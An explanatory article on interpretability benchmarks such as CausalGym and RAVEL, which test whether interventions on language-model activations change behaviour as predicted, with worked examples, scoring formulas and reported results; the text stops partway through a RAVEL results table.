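# Benchmarks for testing whether interpretability interventions change model behaviour as intended

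## What it means to intervene on a language model and score the result

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal quantities in a neural network represent which concepts, and which parts of the network carry out which steps of a computation. Its findings are often claims about location, for example that one direction in layer 10 of a language model encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers usually test such a claim by changing that quantity while the model is running. If the claim is right, the model should continue a singular sentence as if it were plural, and the rest of its behaviour should stay the same. Benchmarks in this area fix the inputs, the predicted changes and the scoring rule in advance, so that different methods are tested in the same way.

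A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector that some component of the network produces for a given input. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its result to. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) calls the residual stream an information bottleneck because anything in the input that affects the output must be present in the residual stream of at least one token at every layer. That makes it the natural place to look for a concept and to change one. An intervention changes an activation while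 the model is running and lets the later layers compute from the new value.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The older way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects, the activation contains that information, but the model may not use it. This difference is easy to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

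*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three digits i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j correctly for every input, but overwriting that unit with 9, or with 1,000, leaves the output at 6.

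The same thing happens in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They then looked for where the model computes the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. They could detect that relation with probes at nearly every location they tried, but intervening on it changed the answer in the right way at only a few. Some of a probe's accuracy can come from memorisation, so they also subtracted its accuracy on a control task with random labels, and the mismatch between the probe and intervention results remained.

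Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to confirm with causal experiments. This limits the use of probes for explanation, but a probe may still work well as an alarm for a certain kind of input, which requires only that the information be present.

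To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, amnesic probing (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) removes the probe's direction from the activation and measures how much worse the model performs. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (1, 3) leaves (0, 3). If performance falls, the deleted information probably mattered. If performance doesn't fall, the information may still matter, because the model may contain a second copy elsewhere. The deletion can also leave some of the property behind or remove other concepts with it.

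### The interchange intervention

Replacing the information gives a sharper test than deleting it. An interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching, uses two inputs, called the base and the source (some papers call the source the counterfactual input). The researcher runs the model on the source and records the activation at a chosen place, then runs the model on the base and writes all or part of the recorded value into the same place.

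Suppose an activation has two numbers, though a real model's would have thousands. The base gives (1, 3) and the source gives (4, 1). Swapping the whole activation would produce (4, 1). If the hypothesis is that the concept lies along the direction (1, 0), the intervention should change only the component along that direction. This component is 1 in the base and 4 in the source, so the intervention adds 3 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The result is (4, 3), which the later layers then process.

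For any direction a of length one, any base b and any source s, with f(b) and f(s) for the two activations, the new activation is

f(b) + ((f(s) − f(b))·a) a

The dot product measures how far apart the source and base are along a, and the formula moves the base by exactly that distance. This works only if a has length 1. With a = (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the same formula would give (13, 3), a large overshoot.

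The direction does not have to correspond to a single number in the vector. With the diagonal a = (1, 1)/√2 and the same two activations, the result is (1.5, 3.5). The swap has changed the sum of the two numbers to 5, as in the source, but kept their difference at −2, as in the base, even though both quantities depend on the same two numbers. This is why researchers look beyond single neurons, which tend to help represent several concepts at once.

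A featurizer generalizes this idea. It maps an activation to a new set of coordinates, and a second map goes back. To intervene through a featurizer, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, translate the base activation into features, set one feature to the value it has on the source, and translate back. In the diagonal example the featurizer is a rotation, which can be reversed without losing information. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, does lose information because its reconstruction is never perfect. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the reconstruction error is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

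### Causal models and interchange intervention accuracy

So far, we have only a loose prediction that swapping the "plural" part should make the output plural. A causal model makes this prediction exact. It is an algorithm written as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from others. Intervening on a causal model means replacing one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaving every other rule unchanged.

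Geiger and colleagues use the sum of three digits x, y and z as their running example. The hypothesised algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9, and substituting that value for S in the base computation changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 3 = 12. If a location L in the network represents S, then copying the activation at L from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 as well.

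When the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for the other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every intervention, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matched interventions on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

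The hand-built adder from the previous section shows that a unit can have perfect probe accuracy but low IIA. A probe reads x + y perfectly from the first unit, which makes it a candidate for S. But swapping that unit leaves the output at 6, where the algorithm predicts 12. Over all pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9, the network and the algorithm agree only when both inputs have the same x + y, which is 6.7% of pairs. Swapping the middle unit does change the output, but to 15, because the swap also transfers z. The result matches the algorithm only when both inputs have the same z, which is 10% of pairs. No single unit implements S, even though the network adds correctly on every input.

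Success on those 6.7% is also uninformative, because they are exactly the pairs where the algorithm predicts no change. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out "impactful" pairs, on which the intervention changes the causal model's output. The first unit scores zero on these pairs. An IIA figure alone is hard to interpret for the same reason. When there are only two possible answers, an intervention that does nothing can reach 50% if half of the pairs call for no change.

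On the sentence-pair task they used a stricter measure than IIA. They ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every variable in their causal model. A recurrent network trained on the same data had much smaller groups, in line with its lower accuracy on the task (46%, against 88% for BERT). The best location for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective of the first sentence's object. The explanation covers only the examples in the group, not how BERT handles the rest.

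The result of an intervention depends on the location and featurizer chosen. Researchers can try locations one by one, or they can train a direction until the swap produces the desired output, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. But a flexible enough featurizer can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choice.

### Four tests of an explanation

Interchange is one of four causal tests that recur in the literature. Barez and colleagues set them out together.

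| Test | What the researcher does | What failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Replaces the component's activations with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour disappears | The model does not use the component, or another pathway can stand in for it |
| Sufficiency | Replaces everything outside the component and measures how much of the behaviour remains | The explanation leaves out parts that the behaviour needs |
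| Interchange | Swaps the component's activation between inputs and checks for the predicted answer | The component may matter, but it does not carry the variable in the claim |
| Specificity | Applies the same change while the model does other tasks | The component serves other behaviours too, or the change does general damage |

Suppose a model gets 90% of a task right, 18% with a component knocked out, and 72% with only that component left intact. Necessity is the share of performance lost in the knockout, 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. Sufficiency is the share kept when only the component is intact, 72/90 = 0.8. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the knockout lowers the target score by 72 points and each of two control scores by 12, specificity is 72/96 = 0.75. Specificity depends heavily on the choice of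 controls, and it will be misleadingly high if they have no connection to the component. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random sets of components of the same size.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one in a broken run brings the behaviour back, but knocking one out of a healthy run does nothing. If the behaviour needs both, knocking one out removes it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore backs the advice of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) to patch in both directions, from the healthy run into the broken one and from the broken run into the healthy one. It objects that researchers often report a successful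 patch as though they had found *the* mechanism, when the experiment shows only that changing this component is enough to shift the output. This is also a weaker sense of "sufficient" than the one in the table, which requires the component to keep the behaviour going alone.

Knocking something out means replacing its value, and the obvious replacements are zero, an average, or random noise. The later layers may never have received such a value during training. If every real input gives a first number between 1 and 5, no text would produce the activation (0, 3), and garbled output may be due more to the strange state than to the loss of the concept. Huang and colleagues make the general point that most conceivable interventions set activations to values that no input ever produces. An interchange intervention reduces this problem by taking its values from a real run, but the resulting combination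 may still be one that no input produces. In the worked example, 4 came from one input and 3 from another, and there may be no single input that gives (4, 3). An interchange intervention also allows a much more demanding test, because researchers can predict a particular new answer, whereas with zeros they can predict only that something will break.

### Where the tests came from

This approach comes directly from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the illness. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads (the units that move information between token positions) as intermediate steps, like the aspirin.

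The study measured gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. To find how much of this shift passes through one neuron, the researchers kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it has for "man". They called the resulting change the indirect effect. This is an interchange intervention, though they didn't use that name. To measure the direct effect, they did the reverse, changing the word and holding the neuron at its old value. In a related test on pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. These comparisons are exact because a network can be run on the same sentence with and without the intervention, whereas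 a clinical trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect flows through a component, but doesn't show what the component represents. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues addressed this by tying each location to a variable in a causal model. In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which tests whether behaviour stays the same instead of whether it changes as predicted. According to Barez and colleagues, it replaces activations with ones from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks that the behaviour survives. In the addition example, if a location holds only x + y, replacing its value during a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from (0, 3, 7) should leave the output at 6, because x + y is 3 for both inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later described patching,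 mediation analysis, scrubbing, SAEs and DAS in one formal language.

Researchers came to describe interventions in a common language, but they did not adopt common tests. Arora and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers had evaluated new methods only on one-off datasets. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues say in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026) that most studies rely on ad hoc evaluations, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare techniques. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits (subsets of the network that supposedly carry out a task) by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far they shift the output, although people use all three to steer models. A good score on one of these measures is weak evidence of how the method would do on the others.

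## CausalGym: testing directions for grammatical features

Arora and colleagues built CausalGym so that methods that look for a single direction in the residual stream could be evaluated on a shared test instead of one-off ones. Each method proposes a direction for a grammatical feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural. The researchers run an interchange intervention along that direction and measure how far the model's prediction moves towards the word that fits the source sentence. Grammar suits this test because changing one word early in a sentence often requires a particular word later, so there is little doubt about what a successful swap should do.

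### From SyntaxGym to paired sentences

The sentences come from SyntaxGym, which tests how well language models have learned English grammar by comparing grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. After "The author near the senators", for example, a model should give "is" a higher probability than "are". The plural "senators" is a distractor, so a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will wrongly favour "are".

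An interchange intervention needs something different, namely two grammatical sentences that call for different words. Arora and colleagues therefore kept only the grammatical versions, stopped each sentence just before the word of interest, and held everything else constant, including the distractor:

- The author near the senators ⇒ is
- The authors near the senators ⇒ are

SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, too few to train on. CausalGym turns these items into templates, fills the slots with words from different items, and manually removes options that produce doubtful grammar. For each task, it samples 200 pairs for training and 50 for testing, then uses every pair in both directions. This gives 400 training and 100 test examples, with no overlap between the two sets.

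CausalGym starts from SyntaxGym's 33 tests, drops two that yielded no grammatical pairs, and merges six about reflexive pronouns into three. It adds a task on pronoun gender ("John walked because" ⇒ "he", "Jane walked because" ⇒ "she"), for a total of 29 tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / The guards behind the managers ⇒ is / are |
| Licensing (words that need a certain context) | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown ⇒ any / some |
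| Garden paths (sentences that invite a wrong first reading) | 6 | The infant who was brought / The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen ⇒ by / full stop |
| Gross syntactic state (whether a main clause is still to come) | 4 | While the lawyers / The lawyers lost the plans ⇒ they / full stop |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that / I know what the uncle grabbed ⇒ him / full stop |

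### Scoring a swap

The score is the log odds-ratio. With "is" as the base's word and "are" as the source's, it is

ln [ p(is) / p(are) × p′(are) / p′(is) ]

where p is the probability on the base sentence before the swap and p′ the probability after it. Suppose the model gives "is" 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.6 afterwards. The odds were 8 to 1 for "is" and are now 3 to 1 for "are", so the score is ln(8 × 3) = 3.18. A swap with no effect scores 0.

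Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, this measure has no threshold. If the swap had left "is" at 0.5 and "are" at 0.25, "is" would still be the more likely word, but the score would be ln(8 × 0.5) = 1.39. The measure also has no upper limit. If the model gives "are" 0.8 and "is" 0.1 on the real source sentence, a swap that reproduces these probabilities exactly scores ln(8 × 8) = 4.16, and a swap that raises the ratio of "are" to "is" further scores more.

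The formula also uses the probabilities of only two words. A swap that left "is" at 0.0002 and "are" at 0.0006 would score the same 3.18 as the first example, even though nearly all the probability had gone to other words, which may make no sense. CausalGym therefore measures whether a direction controls the choice between two words, but does not check what else the swap changes.

Arora and colleagues try each method at every layer and in every region of the sentence (such as the subject, the preposition or the distractor), always at the region's last token. To get one score for each method on a task, they average over the test examples, take the best region's score in each layer, and then average those best scores over the layers. For example, if a model had two layers and a method scored 4, 1 and 0 in three regions of the first layer and 0.5, 0.5 and 2 in the same regions of the second,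 its overall score would be (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

A method thus does well if it finds one effective region in every layer. This is a reasonable requirement, because the residual stream is an information bottleneck. But the score ignores the other regions. A method that scored 4 in every region of the first layer and 2 in every region of the second would also get 3, even if the model stored the feature in only one region per layer. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a method can identify regions where a feature is absent.

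### Seven ways to choose a direction

DAS starts with a random direction. At each training step, it performs the swap on four training examples and adjusts the direction to raise the probability that the model then gives the source's word. It minimises the sum of −log p′(source's word) over the training examples. The model's weights stay fixed. CausalGym trains DAS for only 100 steps, one pass through the 400 examples.

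DAS is the only one of the seven methods that sees the model's output during training. The others look only at activations, in some cases with labels attached:

- For a linear probe, the direction is its list of weights, one for each number in the activation.
- Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same difference but adjusts for how much the activations vary within each class, multiplying by the inverse of their covariance matrix.
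- Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
- k-means, also without labels, sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres.
- The baseline is a random direction.

A direction that classifies well can work poorly for interventions, as an example with LDA shows. Suppose the plural and singular averages differ by (3, 1), and within each class the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. Difference in means gives the direction (3, 1). LDA divides each number by its variance and gives (1/3, 1), which relies mostly on the second number because it is less noisy. Swapping along the LDA direction changes an average singular activation by (0.6, 1.8) instead of the full (3, 1). If the later layers use the first number, the intervention makes only a fifth of the intended change.

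A probe's score also depends heavily on how the researchers train it. On the tuning examples for Pythia-70M, a plain probe scored 1.72, and one with a penalty on large weights scored up to 2.70. Arora and colleagues leave the reason open. The penalty may help partly because, when very strong, it pulls the probe's weights towards the difference in means, which is itself a decent direction for intervening.

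### What the methods scored

CausalGym tests the Pythia family of language models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. The table gives averages over all 29 tasks. "Accuracy" is how often the unmodified model prefers the right word; guessing would score 50%. The last three columns give scores after subtracting the score on a control task.

| Model | Accuracy | DAS | Probe | Means | DAS, less control | Probe, less control | Means, less control |
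|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 62% | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 77% | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 82% | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 86% | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 86% | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 2.8B | 88% | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 89% | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

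Before the subtraction, DAS scores much higher than the other methods. On Pythia-1B it scores 10.74 against the probe's 3.66, and it beats the probe on all 29 tasks. The scores are logarithms, so 3.66 means that the odds between the two words shift by a factor of about 39, and 10.74 means a factor of about 46,000. k-means (2.13) and PCA (2.07) score well below the probe, and LDA (0.29) barely beats a random direction (0.03).

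PCA's average score combines very different results across tasks. On the three tasks about subject-verb agreement, it scores below 0.4, while difference in means scores around 4. On the two tasks about "ever" and "never", it scores 6.6 or more, almost level with difference in means. This is probably because these sentences open with either "No" or "The", and the contrast between them is the main source of variation at that position. Subject nouns vary in many ways besides number, and PCA uses no labels to single out number.

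DAS's score is less impressive when compared with that of a full swap, which replaces the whole activation with the source's and scores 4.23 on Pythia-1B. In the last layer, at the last token, a full swap makes the model behave exactly as it does on the source sentence, so scores far above the full swap's mean that DAS shifts the model's behaviour further than a real change of subject would.

Swapping one direction can change the model's output more than swapping the whole activation. Suppose the source activation differs from the base by (3, −2), and the model's preference for "are" equals the sum of the activation's two components. The full swap raises the preference by 3 − 2 = 1. Swapping only the first component raises it by 3, because the second keeps its base value and doesn't lower the preference. DAS can search for such directions because it measures which changes raise the probability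 of the target word.

### The control task and why the ranking changes

A method that can adjust a direction until the model outputs "are" might be able to make it output anything. Wu and colleagues had found in 2023 that a variant of DAS has sizeable effects even in randomly initialised networks. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task, an idea Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes in 2019.

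CausalGym's control task keeps the sentences the same but replaces the two expected next words with "dog" and "give". In the pronoun task, "John walked because" should now lead to "dog" and "Jane walked because" to "give". English grammar doesn't support these pairings, so a high score must come from the method's flexibility. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score, calculated at each layer and region before taking the best region and averaging over layers.

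When control scores are subtracted, DAS falls from 10.74 to 3.34 on Pythia-1B, while the probe rises from 3.66 to 4.24. The probe then leads on every model from 160M parameters upwards. In the regions where DAS does best on the real tasks, its control score must average at least 7.4 (10.74 − 3.34), which means it can also make the model choose between "dog" and "give" quite well.

This is most extreme on one of the "ever"/"never" tasks. DAS scores 14.09 there but has a selectivity of 2.02, so it achieves most of its effect with nonsense labels too. The probe scores 7.14 and has a selectivity of 7.12. Its direction depends only on the activations and on how the sentences are grouped, and the control changes neither. The probe therefore cannot fit the control's labels, "dog" and "give", and swapping the value along its direction barely changes the model's choice between them.

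More strangely, the probe's score goes *up*. This can happen only if some control scores are negative, meaning the swap favours the wrong nonsense word. The two cleft tasks are the clearest case. "What the young man did was" calls for a verb such as "make", and "What the young man ate was" calls for "for". The control pairs "did" with "dog" and "ate" with "give". But "give" is a verb, so a swap that correctly makes the model expect a verb also makes it expect "give" when the control calls for "dog". This is apparently why the probe's selectivity on the shorter cleft task (11.38) is higher than its score (5.59).

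So the control words are less neutral than they should be. Excluding the two cleft tasks cuts the probe's lead over DAS in average selectivity on Pythia-1B from 0.90 to 0.53 (3.86 against 3.33). However, DAS has higher selectivity on 10 of the 29 tasks, including all four on gross syntactic state.

Selectivity is a useful warning about raw DAS scores, but it does not show how much of a score is genuine. DAS trains one direction for the real task and another for the control. Even if the first direction matched the model's own feature exactly, subtracting the control score would still lower its result because of how well the second direction performs. The control barely tests methods that do not use the output, since they could not fit arbitrary words.

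The subtraction can also leave selectivity too high. Pythia-14M gets only 38% on one of the "ever"/"never" tasks, which is worse than guessing. A full swap scores just 0.10 there, so there is almost no difference in behaviour for a direction to capture. DAS still scores 5.50, and its selectivity is 1.13, compared with 0.12 for the probe. Selectivity is therefore best read alongside the model's accuracy and the full-swap score.

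CausalGym's result about probes is modest but may be its most solid. On Pythia-1B, swapping the probe's single direction is nearly as selective as swapping the entire activation (4.24 against 4.29), and its raw score is also close. This supports the idea that many of these grammatical features lie mostly along one direction.

Arora and colleagues note that the sentences are all English, every feature has only two values, and each method is limited to one direction, so the benchmark can't show how the methods would compare on features that need more than one. They also note that all Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, and that other training data might lead to different mechanisms. They used DAS to follow two of the mechanisms through Pythia-1B's training, and others have since used it for further work in linguistics.

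### Do different English constructions share a mechanism?

In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but appears earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" looks different but has the same relation between "gazelle" and "ate", and many theories of grammar treat the two alike. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also treat them alike.

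They used seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts, and trained DAS directions with CausalGym's settings and score. The new step was to train a direction on some constructions and test it on another. For example, they could learn a direction from "I know who/that the man liked" and then swap the values along it between the two versions of "It was the boy/clear that the man liked". If the model then treats the second sentence as though it had (or lacked) a gap, it probably processes the two constructions partly in the same way.

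This is a harder test for DAS than the original benchmark because the direction cannot adapt to the construction it is evaluated on. The researchers also added two controls of their own. The first is subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no filler. The second compares verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which lead to the same next words as the main task ("." or "him") for a different reason. A direction that only made the model produce those words should work there too.

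In Pythia-1.4B, directions transferred to constructions outside the training set significantly better than to either control, at every position in the one-clause sentences and nearly every position in the two-clause ones. Results were similar in the two larger Pythia models tested. This is decent evidence that the model reuses part of its mechanism across constructions.

The transfer was far from complete, though. A direction worked much better when the filler in the test sentences matched the training sentences in animacy ("who" or "what"), though standard accounts of these constructions give animacy no special role. At the verb, the researchers' regression estimates a score of about 11.2 when animacy matches and 6.9 when it doesn't. Whether the construction had been in the training set made no significant difference there. They suggest that the animacy effect resembles priming in people,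 which is stronger when sentences share words. But changing the animacy usually also changes the expected word, from "him" to "it", so some of the effect may come from DAS fitting the particular words it was trained on.

Boguraev and colleagues next tested which constructions yield directions that also work on other constructions. They expected directions from common constructions to work on rare ones, as if the model handled rare constructions by reusing mechanisms from common ones. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences, relative clauses appear 504 times and pseudo-clefts ("What the man built was...") only 6 times. The data weakly support the prediction, but there are only seven constructions and two of them don't fit. Directions from relative clauses transfer poorly although relative clauses are the most common construction, and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked") gains little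 from other constructions' directions although it is rare. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the others. This is plausible, and their regressions find more transfer between similar constructions, but with so few cases the explanation needs an independent test.

Directions from one-clause sentences also carried over only weakly to sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to the first noun, became less effective at "said", and gradually recovered towards the second verb. The early success is unsurprising because the model reads from left to right and the two kinds of sentence have the same structure before "said".

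### The same test across languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between languages instead of between constructions. They trained a direction for number agreement in, say, English and swapped it in Italian sentences, where success means shifting the model's prediction from "è" to "sono". The study covers number agreement in 12 languages, pronoun gender in 13 and one filler-gap construction in 7, for 15 languages altogether. It uses mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2 instead of Pythia. Accuracy on the tasks themselves was at least 90% for 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and task.

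This study also uses the "dog" and "give" labels, translated into each language, but for a different purpose. CausalGym trains DAS on the nonsense labels to test what it can learn from them. Here, the researchers trained directions on the real task and checked whether those directions also affected the model's predictions of the nonsense words. A low score therefore means that the trained direction is specific to the right words. It doesn't show that DAS would have failed if trained on nonsense labels. The main evidence that the results don't just reflect DAS's flexibility is that the directions transfer to new languages.

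The researchers ran two more controls. They applied each direction to the other grammatical tasks, where it should have no effect. They also kept the grammar but changed the words, for example from "is/are" to "has/have", following Kumon and Yanaka (2026) in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. A direction for number should still work after this change, unlike one that only raises the probability of "are".

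Across all four models and all three phenomena, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to the nonsense labels or the other tasks. For number agreement, the changed-word test clearly supports an abstract feature rather than one tied to particular words. For filler-gap sentences, scores with new words were higher than with nonsense labels, but the difference was not significant at most positions. The researchers suggest this may be because they used fewer languages and divided by the within-language score, which is very high for this construction. They did not run the changed-word test for pronoun gender because they lacked suitable replacements for "he" and "she" in every language.

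Directions transferred better between languages with similar syntax. The researchers measured syntactic similarity with an existing database of grammatical properties, and similarity predicted transfer at all nine sentence positions they tested. Belonging to the same language family predicted transfer less consistently. Some languages worked well as both sources and targets of transfer, and these tended to have syntax close to that of the rest of the sample.

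The cause of this pattern is unclear, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share related words and break into similar tokens. Boguraev and colleagues say they have too little data to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer, because it also beat the controls between languages with different scripts. The researchers conclude that the amount of training data has little effect, but they could study this only in mGPT, with 7 to 13 languages per task. For pronoun gender, how much a language acts as a hub correlates with its share of the training data (0.72) almost as strongly as with its closeness to the other languages (0.85).

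## RAVEL: changing one fact about an entity and leaving the rest alone

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) to measure whether an intervention changes the fact it targets and whether it leaves other facts about the same entity alone. For example, if an intervention changes Paris's continent to Asia inside a language model, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". CausalGym's score would not reflect a change in the second answer to "Japanese", because it compares only two candidate words for the sentence being tested.

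### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
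| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duties, industry, work location, gender bias |

Most prompts leave an attribute's value blank, either in a sentence or in the format of a data file. RAVEL also includes Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity without prompting for any of these attributes, and uses them only as source inputs. A method may therefore have to find Tokyo's continent in the activations for "Tokyo is a large city".

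RAVEL divides the data in two ways. The Entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same prompt templates throughout. It tests whether a feature found on some cities works on others. The Context split divides the templates instead and keeps the entities the same, so it tests whether the feature still works when the question is worded differently.

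An intervention on a fact is hard to interpret if the model doesn't know the fact. For their experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues therefore kept the prompts and the 2,800 entities on which the model was most accurate. Its average accuracy on these was between 94% and 97% for each entity type.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

RAVEL gives each attribute two scores, Cause and Iso (for "isolation"). Cause is the share of interventions on the attribute's feature that change the answer about that attribute to the source entity's value. Iso is the share of interventions on the same feature that leave the answer about another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso.

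In the example below, the base entity is Paris, the source is Tokyo, and the target is the continent.

| Prompt | Required answer | Imperfect edit | Whole activation swapped | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Asia | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese | French |
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan | Japan | France |
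| **Cause** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Iso** | | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Disentangle** | | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns show trivial edits. One swaps the whole activation, so the model answers every question about Paris as if it were about Tokyo. The other changes nothing, so even the answer that should change stays the same. Neither edit requires knowing where the model represents the continent, yet both get half the maximum score.

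In practice, when Huang and colleagues swapped the entire activation at the last token of the entity's name, the score was 40.5% on the Entity split and 39.5% on the Context split. The swap probably falls short of 50% because the other tokens in the name still belong to the base entity, so it often fails to transfer the source's answer. They didn't report a score for changing nothing, but Llama2-7B answers about 95% of these prompts correctly, so that score should be around 48%. A method that scores near 48% may therefore have found very little.

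### Learning which part to swap

Huang and colleagues intervened in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They compared methods trained only on activations, or on activations and attribute labels, with methods trained on how the model's answer changes.

Differential binary masking (DBM) is one of the latter. It searches for a set of neurons, here meaning individual numbers in the activation, that together carry the attribute. Each neuron gets a trainable weight between 0 and 1, which sets the source's share in a mix of the base and source values. With base (1, 3), source (4, 1) and weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the new activation is (3.7, 2.6). Training raises the probability of the source's answer, penalises the use of many neurons and gradually forces each weight towards 0 or 1. If the weights end up at 1 and 0, the new activation is (4, 3), so the intervention replaces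 the first neuron's value with the source's and leaves the second unchanged.

Unlike DBM, DAS can swap the sum of two neurons while keeping their difference, as in the diagonal example earlier, because the directions it learns can combine several neurons. In CausalGym it used just one direction, but in RAVEL it learns a subspace of 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 directions out of 4,096, with the size chosen on the development set. A larger subspace usually raises Cause and lowers Iso.

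Neither method's training objective mentions the other attributes. If the easiest way to change the continent also changes the language, nothing in training discourages it. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term, which gives multi-task DAS (MDAS) and multi-task DBM (MDBM):

loss = −log p(source's value of the target) + average of −log p(base's value) over the other attributes

Suppose that after a swap the model gives "Asia" a probability of 0.5 on the continent prompt, "French" 0.9 on the language prompt and "France" 0.2 on the country prompt. The first term is 0.69 and the second is (0.11 + 1.61)/2 = 0.86, for a total of 1.55. Ordinary DAS minimises only the first term, while the multi-task version also minimises the second, which strongly pushes it towards directions that keep "France" as the country answer.

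### Results on Llama2-7B

The table gives Disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | What it learns from | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation swapped | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
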